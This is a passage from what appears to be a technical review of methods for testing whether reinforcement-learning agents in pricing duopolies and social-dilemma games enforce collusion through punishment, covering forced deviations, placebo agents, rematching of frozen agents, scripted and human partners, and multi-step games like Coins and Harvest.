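Both firms now estimate that 1.2 earns 0.2, 1.5 earns nothing and 1.8 earns 0.4, so they charge 1.8 forever. Either could earn 0.5 by charging 1.5, but each tried that price only when its rival was cheaper. If the experimenter forced A to charge 1.5 for one round, B would not respond and A would gain 0.1. Synchronous learning would correct the error after round 3, because each firm would calculate that 1.5 earns 0.5 against a rival charging 1.8. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing* (2022), the same three economists also report that building simple economic reasoning into asynchronous programs changes their prices considerably.

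Errors can also become linked across programs. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, studied Q-learners without memory in a prisoner's dilemma. In one version, each player earns 3.6 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. A player who defects alone earns 3.8 and leaves the other with 1.8. Defecting is always better in a single round, yet the programs spend much of their time cooperating.

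The programs alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. While both cooperate, each occasionally tries defecting and learns that it gives a slightly higher reward. One switches to defecting, and the other soon follows. Mutual defection then lowers both programs' estimates of the reward from defecting. Their estimates for cooperating hardly change, because they now cooperate only when exploring. If they explore in 10 per cent of rounds, choosing either action at random, they update the estimate for their preferred action 19 times as often as the other. The estimates for cooperating therefore still reflect the earlier period of mutual cooperation, and both programs soon return to cooperating.

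Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling. They prove that, in a simplified continuous-time version with identical starting estimates, it can occur only if the exploration rate is below a threshold (about 67 per cent for these payoffs). Even then, some starting estimates lead to permanent defection. The coupling disappears if the programs update all their estimates at the same speed.

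Cycles of defection and cooperation can look like punishment if the programs are still learning during a test. A forced defection lowers the other program's estimated value of cooperating and may lead it to defect, after which both return to cooperation. Freezing the policies removes this effect, because a frozen program without memory plays the same action whatever its rival does.

*Less than meets the eye* (Lambin, 2024) extends this kind of explanation to the market that Calvano and colleagues studied. The programs form their first estimates while their rivals are also experimenting, and those estimates persist as exploration declines. In Lambin's account, this can produce constant high prices as well as cycles, and the apparent punishments are a by-product of the process, not a cause of the high prices.

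Random noise can produce a similar result even without a rival. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) tested Q-learners in a trading market where informed traders know an asset's value and choose how much to order. Other traders place random orders, and a market maker moves the price according to the total. Larger orders move the price more, so traders who collude order less. With two informed traders, each orders 0.71 units per unit of value in the competitive equilibrium and 0.53 in a cartel.

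The Q-learners' orders moved 86 per cent of the way from the competitive level to the cartel level. When Tran and Yu forced one trader to order its one-round best response, the other did not respond. The deviation raised the first trader's profit by 0.053, more than a fifth of one round's competitive profit. Programs designed to maximise only current-round profit restricted their orders even more, going 24 per cent beyond the cartel level.

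Tran and Yu attribute this to a bias that Dou, Goldstein and Ji described in earlier work on trading algorithms. Random orders from other traders make profits vary more for large orders than for small ones. After some bad luck, a program may stop placing a large order and never correct its low estimate of that order's profit. Tran and Yu found the same bias in a program trading alone. At a learning rate of 0.15, a program set to maximize only the current round's profit ordered about 35 per cent too little. When the programs also calculated what other orders would have earned, the bias disappeared, and the two-trader market ended close to the competitive level.

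The test detected responses in other settings, so the lack of one here was not a failure of the test. Tran and Yu applied it to Q-learners in the 15-price duopoly and found that rivals cut their prices by 1.3 times the deviator's cut, compared with 0.29 to 0.44 times for a firm maximising only current profit. In a trading market with much less noise, Q-learners also responded to a deviation, but too weakly to make it unprofitable, and the deviator still gained about 1 per cent of one round's competitive profit.

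### Agents that cannot punish

A placebo is an agent known to have no ability or no reason to punish. It trains in the same market as the agents under test. If it reaches the same high prices, punishment isn't needed to explain them.

As checks, Calvano and colleagues use agents without memory and agents with a discount factor δ near 0. To show why such checks matter, they cite Waltman and Kaymak (2008), who found that Q-learners produced less than the Nash quantity, and that the reduction was even larger when the learners had no memory and ignored the future.

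In the 15-price duopoly, programs without memory made only slightly more profit than the price grid would explain. Settling one step above the Nash price would already give a profit index of about 0.12. With memory, the index fell from over 0.8 to 0.16 as δ fell to 0.35, but then rose slightly as δ fell further. Calvano and colleagues suggest that the rise occurs because δ also affects how fast a program learns. New profit has a relative weight of about α(1 − δ), where α is the learning rate. With α = 0.15, that weight is 0.0075 at δ = 0.95 and 0.15 at δ = 0, 20 times as much. A tester could separate the two effects by lowering α to 0.0075 when setting δ to 0.

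In their 2023 paper, Calvano and colleagues used both placebos to test whether the method of exploration caused spurious collusion. They ran 1,000 simulations for each setting, with two firms selling identical products at a unit cost of 1 to customers who would pay up to 2. Without memory, prices almost always settled at 1.07, the lowest available price above cost, when the programs explored randomly, but settled well above cost when they used optimistic starting values instead. Programs with memory and δ near 0 showed the same contrast. With random exploration and a high δ, profits exceeded 80 per cent of the monopoly level.

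The researchers then forced price cuts. They found punishment behind the high prices produced by random exploration, but not behind those produced by optimistic starting values when the programs had no memory or were short-sighted (δ near 0). The absence of punishment is inevitable for frozen programs without memory. The short-sighted programs are a better check on the test, because they could have responded to the cut but did not.

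Lambin disputes the result for programs without memory, reporting that a memoryless version of the 2020 programs also charges prices above the competitive (Nash) level. Prices slightly above that level would not contradict Calvano and colleagues, who also found small extra profits without memory. Lambin's finding could explain the high prices without punishment only if the memoryless programs came close to the profit index of 0.85 that programs with memory reached.

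If prices fall when the programs lose their memory, this doesn't prove they were using that memory to punish their rivals. Courthoud's self-punishing programs remembered only their own last price and still charged high prices. A useful third placebo is therefore an agent that remembers only its own last price, since it can respond to its own deviations but not to its rival's.

### Changing when the agents update

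Spontaneous coupling depends on both programs switching to high prices at nearly the same time. Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, tested this by making firms update their prices at random times and varying the probability that when one firm updated, the other did so simultaneously.

Programs without memory reached high prices when they updated at the same time and rarely explored. When the firms always updated at different times, profits were close to the competitive level. If both firms are charging low prices and one switches to a high price, the other keeps its low price until its own next update, so the first firm earns little and does not learn to keep its high price.

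Conjeaud and colleagues also switched from simultaneous to separate updates during a run. Two programs, each choosing between a high and a low price, alternated between periods of cooperation and defection over the first 100,000 updates. After the switch, they did not return to mutual cooperation and mostly charged the low price.

Programs with memory still earned high profits with separate updates when they could observe the rival's current price. When they could observe only its average price since their own last update, they earned barely more than programs choosing at random.

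Programs with memory earn high profits when they update separately and prices are visible, which suggests that their high prices don't depend on simultaneous switching. With average prices, the loss of profit could come from separate updates, which disrupt coupling, or from averaging, which makes a price cut harder to notice.

Conjeaud and colleagues looked for punishment by comparing how trained and untrained programs reacted to price cuts. They measured the similarity between price paths with a method that can match patterns unfolding at different speeds, then grouped the paths with a clustering algorithm. The trained programs' reactions formed a distinct cluster when updates were simultaneous, but with separate updates and average prices, they were hard to tell from random reactions.

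This comparison tests whether trained programs react regularly, but a regular reaction need not be punishment. Programs that ignored every cut and immediately returned to the high price would also form a distinct cluster. Showing enforcement still requires evidence on the rival's response and the deviation gain.

### Punishers written by hand

A test may find no punishment because the agents had no way to express it. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso rule this out for the 15-price duopoly with two hand-written policies, a threshold rule and a grim trigger. Both fit into a list of 225 prices, as the learned policies do, and both punished a scripted rival. The grim trigger charges the Nash price again if its own last price was the Nash price, so it needs no separate record that punishment has begun.

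The success of these rules does not show that Q-learning is likely to find them, or that two copies of a rule would work well together. If one firm cut its price, two copies of the threshold rule would take turns charging the Nash price forever, because each responds only to the other's last price.

Win-stay, lose-shift, adapted to 15 prices, is a better check on the attractor argument. Each firm charges 1.78 if both firms charged the same price in the last round, and the available price nearest Nash otherwise. A one-round cut to 1.60 gains about 0.03 immediately and loses about 0.10 in the next round, so the deviation gain is about −0.06 at δ = 0.95. This pair punishes the cut even though it returns to 1.78 from all 225 states within two rounds, so a single attractor doesn't prove that a return is mechanical.

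## Testing an agent with partners it did not train with

When two agents trained together respond to a price cut with a costly price war, each may be following a rule it would apply to any rival, or the response may depend on this particular pair of policies. Tests on the original pair can't distinguish between these explanations, so a tester has to change the partner and keep the agent the same.

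### Rematching frozen agents

For the 15-price duopoly, the procedure has six steps:

1. Train many pairs independently, with the same settings but different random seeds.
2. Freeze every policy.
3. Pair the firm 1 program from one run with the firm 2 program from another.
4. Start the new pair from many different price pairs, since it has no usual prices yet, and let it settle from each.
5. Compare its average price or profit with that of co-trained pairs started in the same way.
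6. Where a new pair settles on high prices, force a deviation and compute the deviation gain.

Each program keeps its old position in step 3 because its list takes the two firms' prices in a fixed order. To pair two firm 1 programs, a tester has to swap that order for one of them.

Learning has to be off because a program that keeps learning adapts to its new partner, and its prices then reflect both its original training and what it has learned since. In the first rematching experiment, Calvano and colleagues turned exploration off but left learning on. The average profit index fell from 85 per cent to about 20 per cent, and they concluded that coordination was "almost completely pair-specific". The programs then settled on new strategies in less than a tenth of the original training time, and profits rose again to somewhat below their earlier level. Someone who saw only the final profits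 would think that collusion had survived the change of partner.

This relearning would cost firms money, because it would happen while their agents set real prices. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso put its length at tens of thousands of rounds. 40,000 rounds would take about four weeks at one price a minute and about four and a half years at one price an hour.

### Prices between strangers

*Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn, 2022) paired trained programs with new partners and turned learning off. It used the same demand formula with a grid of 20 prices and varied the firms' unit cost between 1 and 1.7. Co-trained pairs reached profit indices between 0.70 and 0.87 and, on average, punished a forced price cut. When two programs with the same costs had not trained together, average profits fell to about the Nash level and stayed there however long the programs played.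 With learning switched back on, profits were already above the Nash level in the first 1,000 rounds and eventually regained most of the loss.

They also paired programs with rivals whose costs differed from those of their training partners. The profit index fell by 72 per cent on average, a smaller drop than between programs that had identical costs but had not trained together. Most of the remaining profit went to the firm with the lower cost.

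Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated the frozen test in the 15-price duopoly, with 2,000 random matchings among their 1,024 pairs. The price index fell from 0.669 to 0.134, and 7.4 per cent of the matchings ended up below the Nash price. A forced price cut had no visible effect, because prices were already fluctuating and there was no stable high price to depart from. If both firms charged the average price, an index of 0.134 would correspond to a profit index of about 0.22. That is close to the 20 per cent that Calvano and colleagues saw just after rematching, so the initial fall was similar in the two experiments.

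The index was still only 0.138 when Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched programs whose original pairs had settled on the same price, so different usual prices do not seem to fully explain the low index. Eschenbaum and colleagues point to differences in how programs respond to prices outside their usual play. They show two pairs that had settled on the same high price but responded to the same forced cut with quite different price wars.

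The strangers' prices are also well below those of random lists, so they reflect the low off-path prices that training produces. Strangers keep reaching states that neither visited much late in training, and both tend to charge low prices there. Each may in effect be punishing the other for being unfamiliar, but low prices left over from early training would produce the same pattern.

### Joint-policy correlation

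Other kinds of learning agents have the same difficulty. Lanctot and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a measure of it called joint-policy correlation. The tester trains the same pair of agents several times with different seeds and draws up a square table. The entry in row *i* and column *j* is the average reward when player 1 from run *i* plays with player 2 from run *j*, so co-trained pairs lie on the diagonal and strangers everywhere else. If D is the average on the diagonal and O the average off it, then

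proportional loss = (D − O)/D.

Lanctot and colleagues applied this to small video games. In laser tag, two agents with a limited view score points by hitting each other with a beam. In a gathering game, agents collect apples and do not need to coordinate. The table below compares some of their results with those of the two rematching experiments in the 15-price duopoly.

| Test | Co-trained | Strangers | Loss |
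|---|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, smallest map (points) | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34% |
| Laser tag, largest map (points) | 20.15 | 5.71 | 72% |
| Gathering apples (points) | 147.34 | 146.89 | 0.3% |
| Pricing, Calvano and colleagues (profit index, learning on) | 0.85 | 0.20 | 76% |
| Pricing, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (price index) | 0.669 | 0.134 | 80% |

The loss is large when an agent's best action depends on what the other agent will do, and almost zero when it doesn't. Gathering therefore works as a control, because it shows that changing partners doesn't cause a loss by itself.

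The sizes of the percentage losses for pricing and laser tag cannot be compared, because a percentage loss depends on where zero is on the scale. The pricing indices are zero at the Nash outcome, where firms still earn a profit. The fall from 0.85 to 0.20 therefore cuts the index by 76 per cent but the firms' profit by only 23 per cent.

### Training with more than one partner

If agents overfit to a single partner, training with several should help. When Lanctot and colleagues trained agents against mixtures of other policies, some of them less advanced, the loss in laser tag fell from 34 to 5.5 per cent on the smallest map and from 72 to 15 per cent on the largest.

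For Q-learners, changing partners also alters the rule they learn. In *Algorithmic Cooperation*, Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026) trained programs in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, either with one fixed partner or with partners drawn at random from a group of ten. With a fixed partner, many programs learned to cooperate only after a round in which both had defected. Two such programs alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and a different rival could easily exploit them. With changing partners, this rule disappeared. Far fewer programs cooperated, and those that did mostly used grim trigger. Cooperation stayed below 10 per cent in ten of the twelve combinations of payoffs and discount factors. Groups of ten also took longer to train, so changing partners may not explain the whole difference.

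Eschenbaum and colleagues tried a simpler remedy, giving each program only its own last price as input. Under some cost settings, the programs' high prices then survived a change of partner. This is weaker evidence of collusion than it may seem, because these programs, like Courthoud's self-punishing ones, get no information about their rivals. They can keep prices high with a new partner but can't respond if that partner undercuts them. High prices after rematching therefore don't prove that a punishment rule carries over to new partners, and the tester still needs the forced deviation in step 6.

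### Scripted partners

A rematched partner is as hard to interpret as the agent under test. A scripted partner follows a rule that the tester wrote, so the tester can work out a good response to it. Against a partner that always charges the monopoly price, the agent should undercut, since the partner will not retaliate. Against tit-for-tat, which copies the agent's last price, the agent should keep its price high, and if it does cut, it can bring the partner's price back up by raising its own. Against grim trigger, a single price cut ends cooperation permanently.

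Lopes de Moraes and De Losso played each of their 2,048 agents against nine scripted partners. The agents' price index averaged 0.155 against these partners, compared with 0.67 against the partners they trained with. The average ranged from 0.12 against a partner that always charged the Nash price to 0.22 against one that always charged the monopoly price. An index of 0.22 corresponds to a price of about 1.57, while the most profitable response to the monopoly price is about 1.66. On average, the agents undercut the monopoly-price partner by more than the most profitable amount, so their low prices do not reflect skilled exploitation.

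A test with a grim-trigger partner has to start from cooperation. If play starts from random prices, the partner will usually treat the first round as a price cut and charge the Nash price forever. It then behaves exactly like a partner that always charges the Nash price, so if an agent treats the two alike, the test doesn't show whether it can tell a punisher from a competitor.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso therefore ran a separate test in which they set the previous round's prices at the cooperative level, so that the grim-trigger partner began by cooperating. Within four rounds, 1,577 of the 2,048 agents (77 per cent) had undercut it and set off the permanent punishment. Four of the five agents trained to the original stopping rule did the same. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that the agents have no working model of their opponent.

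The result shows that the agents fail to keep a cooperative arrangement that is on offer, but it is weaker evidence that they would rather cheat than cooperate. If an agent's pair settled on 1.78 each, its list prescribes 1.78 after a round in which both firms charged 1.78. If a grim-trigger partner also cooperated at 1.78, neither would ever change its price. Such an agent can undercut only if the test starts it at some other price, where it is already off path. A fairer test would pair each agent with a grim-trigger partner that cooperates at the agent's usual price, and would force the first cut.

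### People as partners

Experiments with people show how well an agent known to punish deviations does when its partner has to work out its rule. In *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, participants set prices against a frozen Q-learner. Two firms with zero production costs sell identical products to 60 customers, each of whom buys one unit from the cheaper firm if its price is at most 4. Prices are whole numbers from 0 to 5, the Nash price used as the benchmark is 1, and the monopoly price is 4. After each round the game continues with a probability of 95 per cent, which serves as the discount factor δ.

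The program was chosen from the training runs because it earned high profits and responded well in all states, including those it rarely visited. It had learned win-stay, lose-shift, with 4 as the high price and 1 as the low price. This rule enforces the high price because a person who cuts to 3 earns 180 instead of 120, but earns at most 30 in the next round. With δ = 0.95, the deviation gain is 60 − 0.95 × 90, or −25.5.

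Two copies of this program hold the price at 4, and 1,000 pairs of programs trained with the same settings averaged 3.97. When a person faced the program, the average price was 2.61, not significantly different from the 2.48 that two people reached without a program. By the last game, an estimated 61 per cent of participants always cooperated with the program and 10 per cent always charged 1. The other 29 per cent undercut it at 3, charged 1 in the next round so that it would return to 4, and undercut it again. This cycle earns 105 per round on average, less than the 120 from cooperating.

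With two copies of the program and one person, the same cycle is profitable. Cooperation then earns each firm 80 per round, while a person who undercuts alternates between 180 and 20, an average of 100. So an agent's rule can stop deterring undercutting in a new market even if the rule is unchanged, because the number of rivals changes the payoffs. In further sessions, the programs used longer and more complex punishments that people could not profitably exploit, but prices were even lower.

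*Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (Normann, Rulié and colleagues, 2025) used the same two-firm market and the same frozen program, but let participants choose whether the program would set their prices. In 127 markets, one participant used the program and the other set prices by hand. Only 26.6 per cent of those pricing by hand cooperated throughout, and 34.6 per cent of the markets went through the cycle of undercutting. The program earned its owner 21.1 per round in the markets that went through this cycle, compared with 90.4 in the others.

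Unfamiliarity can't fully explain this, because all participants had played 15 practice rounds against the program and had seen figures on its past performance. Normann and colleagues suggest that many of them preferred beating their opponent to earning more, and the threat of losing profit may not deter such players. In each full cycle the undercutter averages 105 per round and the program 15, so the undercutter gives up 15 per round to finish far ahead.

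### What failure with strangers rules out

The rematching results are strong evidence that a tabular Q-learner trained in the 15-price duopoly does not learn a rule that would keep prices high in a new market. This matters for policy because a firm that trains its pricing program in private will usually deploy it against competitors it did not train with.

Results with new partners are much weaker evidence about the original pair. Suppose one pair of grim-trigger firms has agreed on a price of 1.78 and another on 1.85. Within each pair, every price cut triggers permanent punishment and loses money. If a firm from one pair is matched with a firm from the other, each sees a price that it did not agree to, and both charge the Nash price for ever. The price index falls to zero even though both firms punish every deviation. Similarly, the collapse that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found between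 strangers does not undermine their finding that a one-round price cut lost money in 92 per cent of the original pairs.

They argue that a claim about punishment is a claim about the agent, and that their programs learned a convention they follow only with each other. But Harrington's definition of collusion concerns the strategies that firms use with each other, so a convention can satisfy it if departures from it are punished. The best-response check on the original pair tests whether they are punished well enough.

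Agents that did not train together but have exactly the same usual prices would make a sharper test. Each agent's strategy prescribes those prices once they are in place, so the pair will keep to them if play starts there. Eschenbaum and colleagues describe rematched agents that no longer stayed at the shared price, which suggests that their usual prices were not quite equal. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso averaged over all 225 starting states, so their index of 0.138 shows that such pairs seldom reach the shared price, but not whether they would defend it. A tester could start them at that price, force one to cut, and see whether the other's response makes the cut unprofitable.

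## Forcing a deviation in games with many steps and actions

A firm in a pricing game can deviate in one move by charging a different price, but in many games used to study cooperation between learning agents, no single move amounts to a deviation. In Coins, for example, two agents move around a 5 × 5 grid where coins appear in two colours, one for each agent. An agent earns 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points. Agents cooperate by leaving each other's coins alone. A single step may or may not lead to an agent taking the other's coin, so overriding one step usually wouldn't force a deviation. In Harvest, several agents pick apples, which regrow more slowly when fewer remain nearby, and defecting means picking too fast over hundreds of steps.

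### Replacing the agent for a stretch

The usual solution is to train a separate selfish policy and let it control the agent for a set number of steps. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, trained agents twice in the game Coins. Agents rewarded with only their own points learned to take every coin, while agents rewarded with the sum of both agents' points learned to take only coins of their own colour. An agent that follows the selfish policy for k steps and the cooperative policy afterwards makes a deviation of length k.

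The rest of the test is the same as in a pricing game, except that the selfish policy takes control for k steps instead of the experimenter forcing one price. Coins appear at random, so the experimenter starts many runs of each version from the same saved state and compares the averages.

The replacement policy should be selfish rather than hostile. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026) trains a defecting policy that also tries to lower the other agent's reward. Such a policy may give up some of its own reward to harm the other agent, so a loss after using it would be little evidence of whether cheating raises an agent's reward.

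The test also needs a sham replacement, in which a different but equally cooperative policy takes over. One of Lerer and Peysakhovich's agents, Grim, compared each of its partner's moves with what its own cooperative policy would have done, and played selfishly for the rest of the game after the first mismatch. In Coins, a fully cooperative partner averaged −56 points against Grim but 68 against another cooperator. Grim was punishing unfamiliar moves, and without a sham replacement an experimenter would have mistaken this for punishment of theft.

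If the replaced agent has a recurrent network, which carries a summary of past observations from step to step, the experimenter must keep updating that summary during the override. Otherwise the agent resumes with an out-of-date summary and may behave oddly for that reason alone.

### When the deviation changes the world

In the 15-price duopoly, a price cut affects later play only through the agents' memory of it. In a harvesting game, a deviation also leaves fewer apples, and the partner may change its behaviour because fewer apples remain rather than to punish the deviation.

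Suppose an orchard holds at most 20 apples. Two agents pick at the same time in each round, and the apples they leave double before the next round, up to that limit. If each picks 5 from a full orchard, the remaining 10 double and the orchard is full again. The experimenter forces one agent to pick 9 while the other still picks 5, so 6 apples remain and the next round starts with 12.

If both agents otherwise pick a quarter of the available apples, each now picks 3, the remaining 6 double to 12, and the orchard never recovers. The deviator gained 4 apples once and loses 2 in every later round, so at δ = 0.95 its deviation gain is 4 − 38 = −34. Its partner remembers nothing and picks less than before, so a negative deviation gain in a game like this is not evidence of punishment.

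The partner's behaviour can be just as misleading. Compare three partners:

- The proportional partner always picks a quarter of the apples.
- The scrambling partner picks a quarter of a full orchard but half of a depleted one.
- The punishing partner picks 5, or half of the apples if the other agent picked more than 5 in the last round.

After the forced deviation, the scrambling and punishing partners both pick 6. To tell them apart, the experimenter has to set the orchard and the partner's memory separately:

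| Apples in the orchard | Other agent's last pick, as remembered | Proportional picks | Scrambling picks | Punishing picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 12 | 9 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 20 (restored) | 9 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 12 | 5 (memory replaced) | 3 | 6 | 5 |

The test needs all four rows. For example, a partner might pick half only when it both remembers a deviation and sees a depleted orchard. It would pick 5, 6, 5 and 5 in the four rows, and a tester who only restored the apples would wrongly conclude that it never punishes.

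In a simulator, the experimenter can restore the world by copying the apples and both agents' positions from the undisturbed run while leaving the partner's memory as it is. The experimenter can also do the reverse, copying the memory and leaving the world as it is. With a recurrent network, however, the memory holds a record of both the bare trees and the agent that stripped them, so a suddenly full orchard may be unlike anything the partner met in training. A less abrupt version changes the apples during play. In one run the experimenter removes four extra apples while the other agent behaves normally, and in another the experimenter replaces the extra apples as the deviator takes them. None of the studies described below varies world and memory separately in this way.

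A partner that responds only to the state of the orchard may still deter over-picking. For example, the cartel in Green and Porter's model punishes low market prices without knowing whether anyone cheated. *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Eccles, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier agent that defects whenever its own recent rewards are too low, so it would respond to a drought and a theft in the same way. The crossed test identifies what triggers the response, but deciding whether the response is enforcement also requires knowing how a non-punishing agent would behave in the same depleted orchard. If picking half is the most profitable choice there, a partner that does so is only competing.

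*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) offers a related way to divide the effect of a forced action into what comes through the agents' later actions and what comes through the state of the world. To isolate the first part, the method replays the agents' later actions from the disturbed run in a world that the forced action did not change. One example is a simulated case of sepsis in which an AI system recommends treatments and a clinician can overrule it. Changing one decision would have given a failed treatment an 82 per cent chance of success. About 46 per cent of that effect came through later decisions and 54 per cent through the patient's condition.

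In the orchard, this method would measure how much of the deviator's loss came through its partner's picking. It would not explain why the partner picked as it did, because the policies in this framework depend only on the current state. The method would count the scrambling partner's extra apples as an effect of the partner's decisions, even though the partner has no memory of the deviation.

The same problem occurs in pricing when firms have limited stock. *Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets* (Friedrich, Pásztor and Ramponi, 2024) models airlines that sell a fixed number of seats before departure. Each pricing program takes the last prices and the remaining seats as separate inputs. After a forced price cut, the rival has more unsold seats than it otherwise would, and may lower its price just to fill the plane. A tester can easily separate the response to the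 price cut from the response to unsold seats by resetting either input. Friedrich and colleagues report that their agents maintain high prices by reward and punishment. Since no punishment can continue past departure, a tester should also force cuts at several points in the sales period.

### How the early studies tested reciprocity

Lerer and Peysakhovich built an agent, amTFT, that generalises tit-for-tat to games with many steps and actions. It plays the cooperative policy and keeps a running total of what its partner has gained by departing from that policy. To measure each gain, it simulates the game with and without the partner's move. When the total passes a threshold, amTFT plays selfishly until the partner loses more than it gained, and then cooperates again.

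To test it, they made its partner follow the selfish policy for the whole game, and averaged 1,000 games for each pairing. These are the partner's average points in Coins:

| Agent under test | Partner cooperates | Partner defects | Partner's gain from defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 68 | 109 | +41 |
| amTFT | 65 | 32 | −33 |
| Always defects | −56 | 2 | +58 |

The last column gives the undiscounted deviation gain for a permanent override. It is negative only for amTFT, which makes defection unprofitable while still cooperating with cooperators. Its designers programmed it to punish, so this result is a positive control showing that the measure detects punishment when it is there. Because the partner defects to the end, we can't tell whether amTFT forgives. Testing that would require handing control back partway through.

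In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) presented LOLA, a method that trains each agent to allow for the effect of its own behaviour on its partner's next learning step. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with one round of memory, an agent's policy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Foerster and colleagues could read the response to a defection directly from these probabilities, and did not force any agent to defect. Over 50 training runs, they put the probability of tit-for-tat at 81.0 per cent for LOLA agents and 20.8 per cent for ordinary learners. The ordinary learners averaged −1.98 points per round, close to the −2 that both agents get from constant defection. About 20 per cent therefore seems to be what near-constant defectors score on this measure,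 and the figure does not mean that a fifth of ordinary learners reciprocated.

In Coins, the LOLA agents used recurrent networks, which have no such list. The researchers measured the points agents earned and the share of the coins they picked up that were their own colour, which was about 80 per cent. Two agents that never stole, whatever their partner did, would score well on both measures. The Coins result therefore shows that the agents cooperated, but doesn't test whether they reciprocated.

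Eccles and colleagues trained selfish agents, called innovators, alongside imitators that earned an extra reward for being as helpful or harmful as the innovator. They used Coins and two five-player games, Harvest and Cleanup. In Cleanup, apples grow only if someone removes waste from a river, and cleaning earns no reward. Groups with one innovator and four imitators cleaned far more than groups made up only of selfish agents.

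Eccles and colleagues trained a separate network to predict every agent's actions in Cleanup and measured how strongly its predictions linked each pair, to find out who influenced whom. When the imitators matched a hand-written measure of cleaning, the link from innovator to imitator had a strength of 0.97, compared with 0.30 in the other direction and 0.27 between selfish agents. When the imitators had to learn what counted as helpful, the link from innovator to imitator was only 0.35. A strong link shows that the innovator's behaviour helps to predict the imitators' behaviour, but not that the imitators retaliate when the innovator stops cleaning. Forcing the innovator to stay idle for a while would have tested that directly.

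They did run one informative intervention, in which they placed several copies of a trained innovator together without imitators and let the copies keep learning. The copies soon cleaned less and the group's reward fell, so the cooperation depended on the imitators' presence.

### Recent tests with defecting partners

Morri and colleagues' agent learns a cooperative and a defecting policy and switches between them. At each step, it estimates how much worse off its partner's action left it than a cooperative action would have, and adds this shortfall to a running total that cannot fall below zero. When the total exceeds a threshold, the agent defects for K steps and then cooperates again.

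They paired it with a partner trained by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which had learned to defect against copies of itself. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a version of the agent that could only cooperate earned 0.7 points per round, while its partner earned 3.7. When the agent could switch between cooperating and defecting, the two together earned 5.99 out of a possible 6, compared with 2 for a pair of PPO agents. Since the partner was learning throughout, these figures show that the threat of defection taught it to cooperate, and they are not an impulse response.

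The results were less clear in a small two-player version of Cleanup, where agents can also "zap" each other out of play for five rounds:

| | Two cooperative agents | Cooperative agent with PPO | Switching agent with PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zaps attempted in training (thousands) | 11 ± 1.7 | 31 ± 18 | 60 ± 29 |
| Successful zaps (thousands) | 3.3 ± 0.6 | 6 ± 5 | 12 ± 5 |

The first and last columns alone don't show how much of the increase in zapping was punishment. The agent in the middle column serves as a placebo because it has no defecting policy to switch to. It also zapped far more often when its partner changed, which suggests that much of the increase came from the unfamiliar pairing. Punishment did not raise the joint reward, which averaged 18 with the cooperative agent and 16 with the switching one, though this difference was within the spread between runs.

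*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) forces a deviation, but in a simpler game where two agents, one of them a language model, choose quantities. The profit formula gives a joint optimum of 3.75 each and a Nash quantity of 5. In round 6, the experimenters set the opponent's quantity to 5.625, the most profitable deviation against 3.75, and the language model responded with 5.0. A competitor maximizing only its immediate profit would have chosen 4.69, so the response was only slightly harsher than ordinary competition. In round 7, the experimenters cut the opponent's quantity to 2.5, and the model returned to 3.75. Because this conciliatory cut came immediately after the deviation, the run cannot show whether the model would have returned to 3.75 without it.

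### Agents with long memories

Two frozen Q-learners with one round of memory respond to a deviation in the next round or not at all. An agent that keeps a running total can respond much later. If amTFT's threshold is 3 points and each stolen coin adds 1, only the fourth theft triggers punishment, so a shorter deviation would not reveal it. The same problem arises with firms that tolerate a single price cut. The tester has to reload the agent's original memory before each test, because otherwise thefts from one test count towards the next.

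*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) trained agents that take in the whole history of a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. The agents played half their games against other learners and half against randomly drawn fixed strategies, without being told which kind of partner they faced. They learned to work out their partner's strategy during the game and adapt to it.

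Switching off learning no longer holds these agents' behaviour constant, because a network with frozen weights still adapts to what it has seen. Weis and colleagues froze one agent and trained a newcomer against it, which learned to extort the frozen agent by drawing it into cooperation while taking the larger share of the reward. A partner's defections can therefore lead such an agent to cooperate on worse terms instead of retaliating. Its response may also depend on when the deviation comes, because it has much more evidence about its partner after 80 rounds of cooperation than after five. A tester should force the same deviation early and late and record the rest of the game each time.

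Punishment can also fade during a long deviation. In *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026) designed an agent that pays to fine defectors and fines them less often if they don't improve. Against a partner that always defected, it punished often at first, then less. A short deviation would show an agent that punishes defection, while measurements from late in a long one would suggest an agent that tolerates it. Both would be accurate for their part of the game, and a partner that kept defecting might eventually profit.

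### Who is punished in a group

Morri and colleagues restrict their method to two players because a punishment then has only one possible target. In larger groups, an agent may punish the deviator alone or behave in a way that hurts everybody.

Tang and colleagues' public goods game shows the difference. Each of five players decides whether to put 1 unit into a pool, which triples and is then shared equally. If all contribute, each ends up with a profit of 2. A player who holds back alone earns 2.4, a gain of 0.4. The others can respond by withholding their own contributions for one round while the deviator contributes again, or by fining the deviator 0.7 each at a cost of 0.7 to themselves:

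| Response by the other four | Deviator loses | Each of the others loses |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold contributions for one round | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| Fine the deviator | 2.8 | 0.7 |

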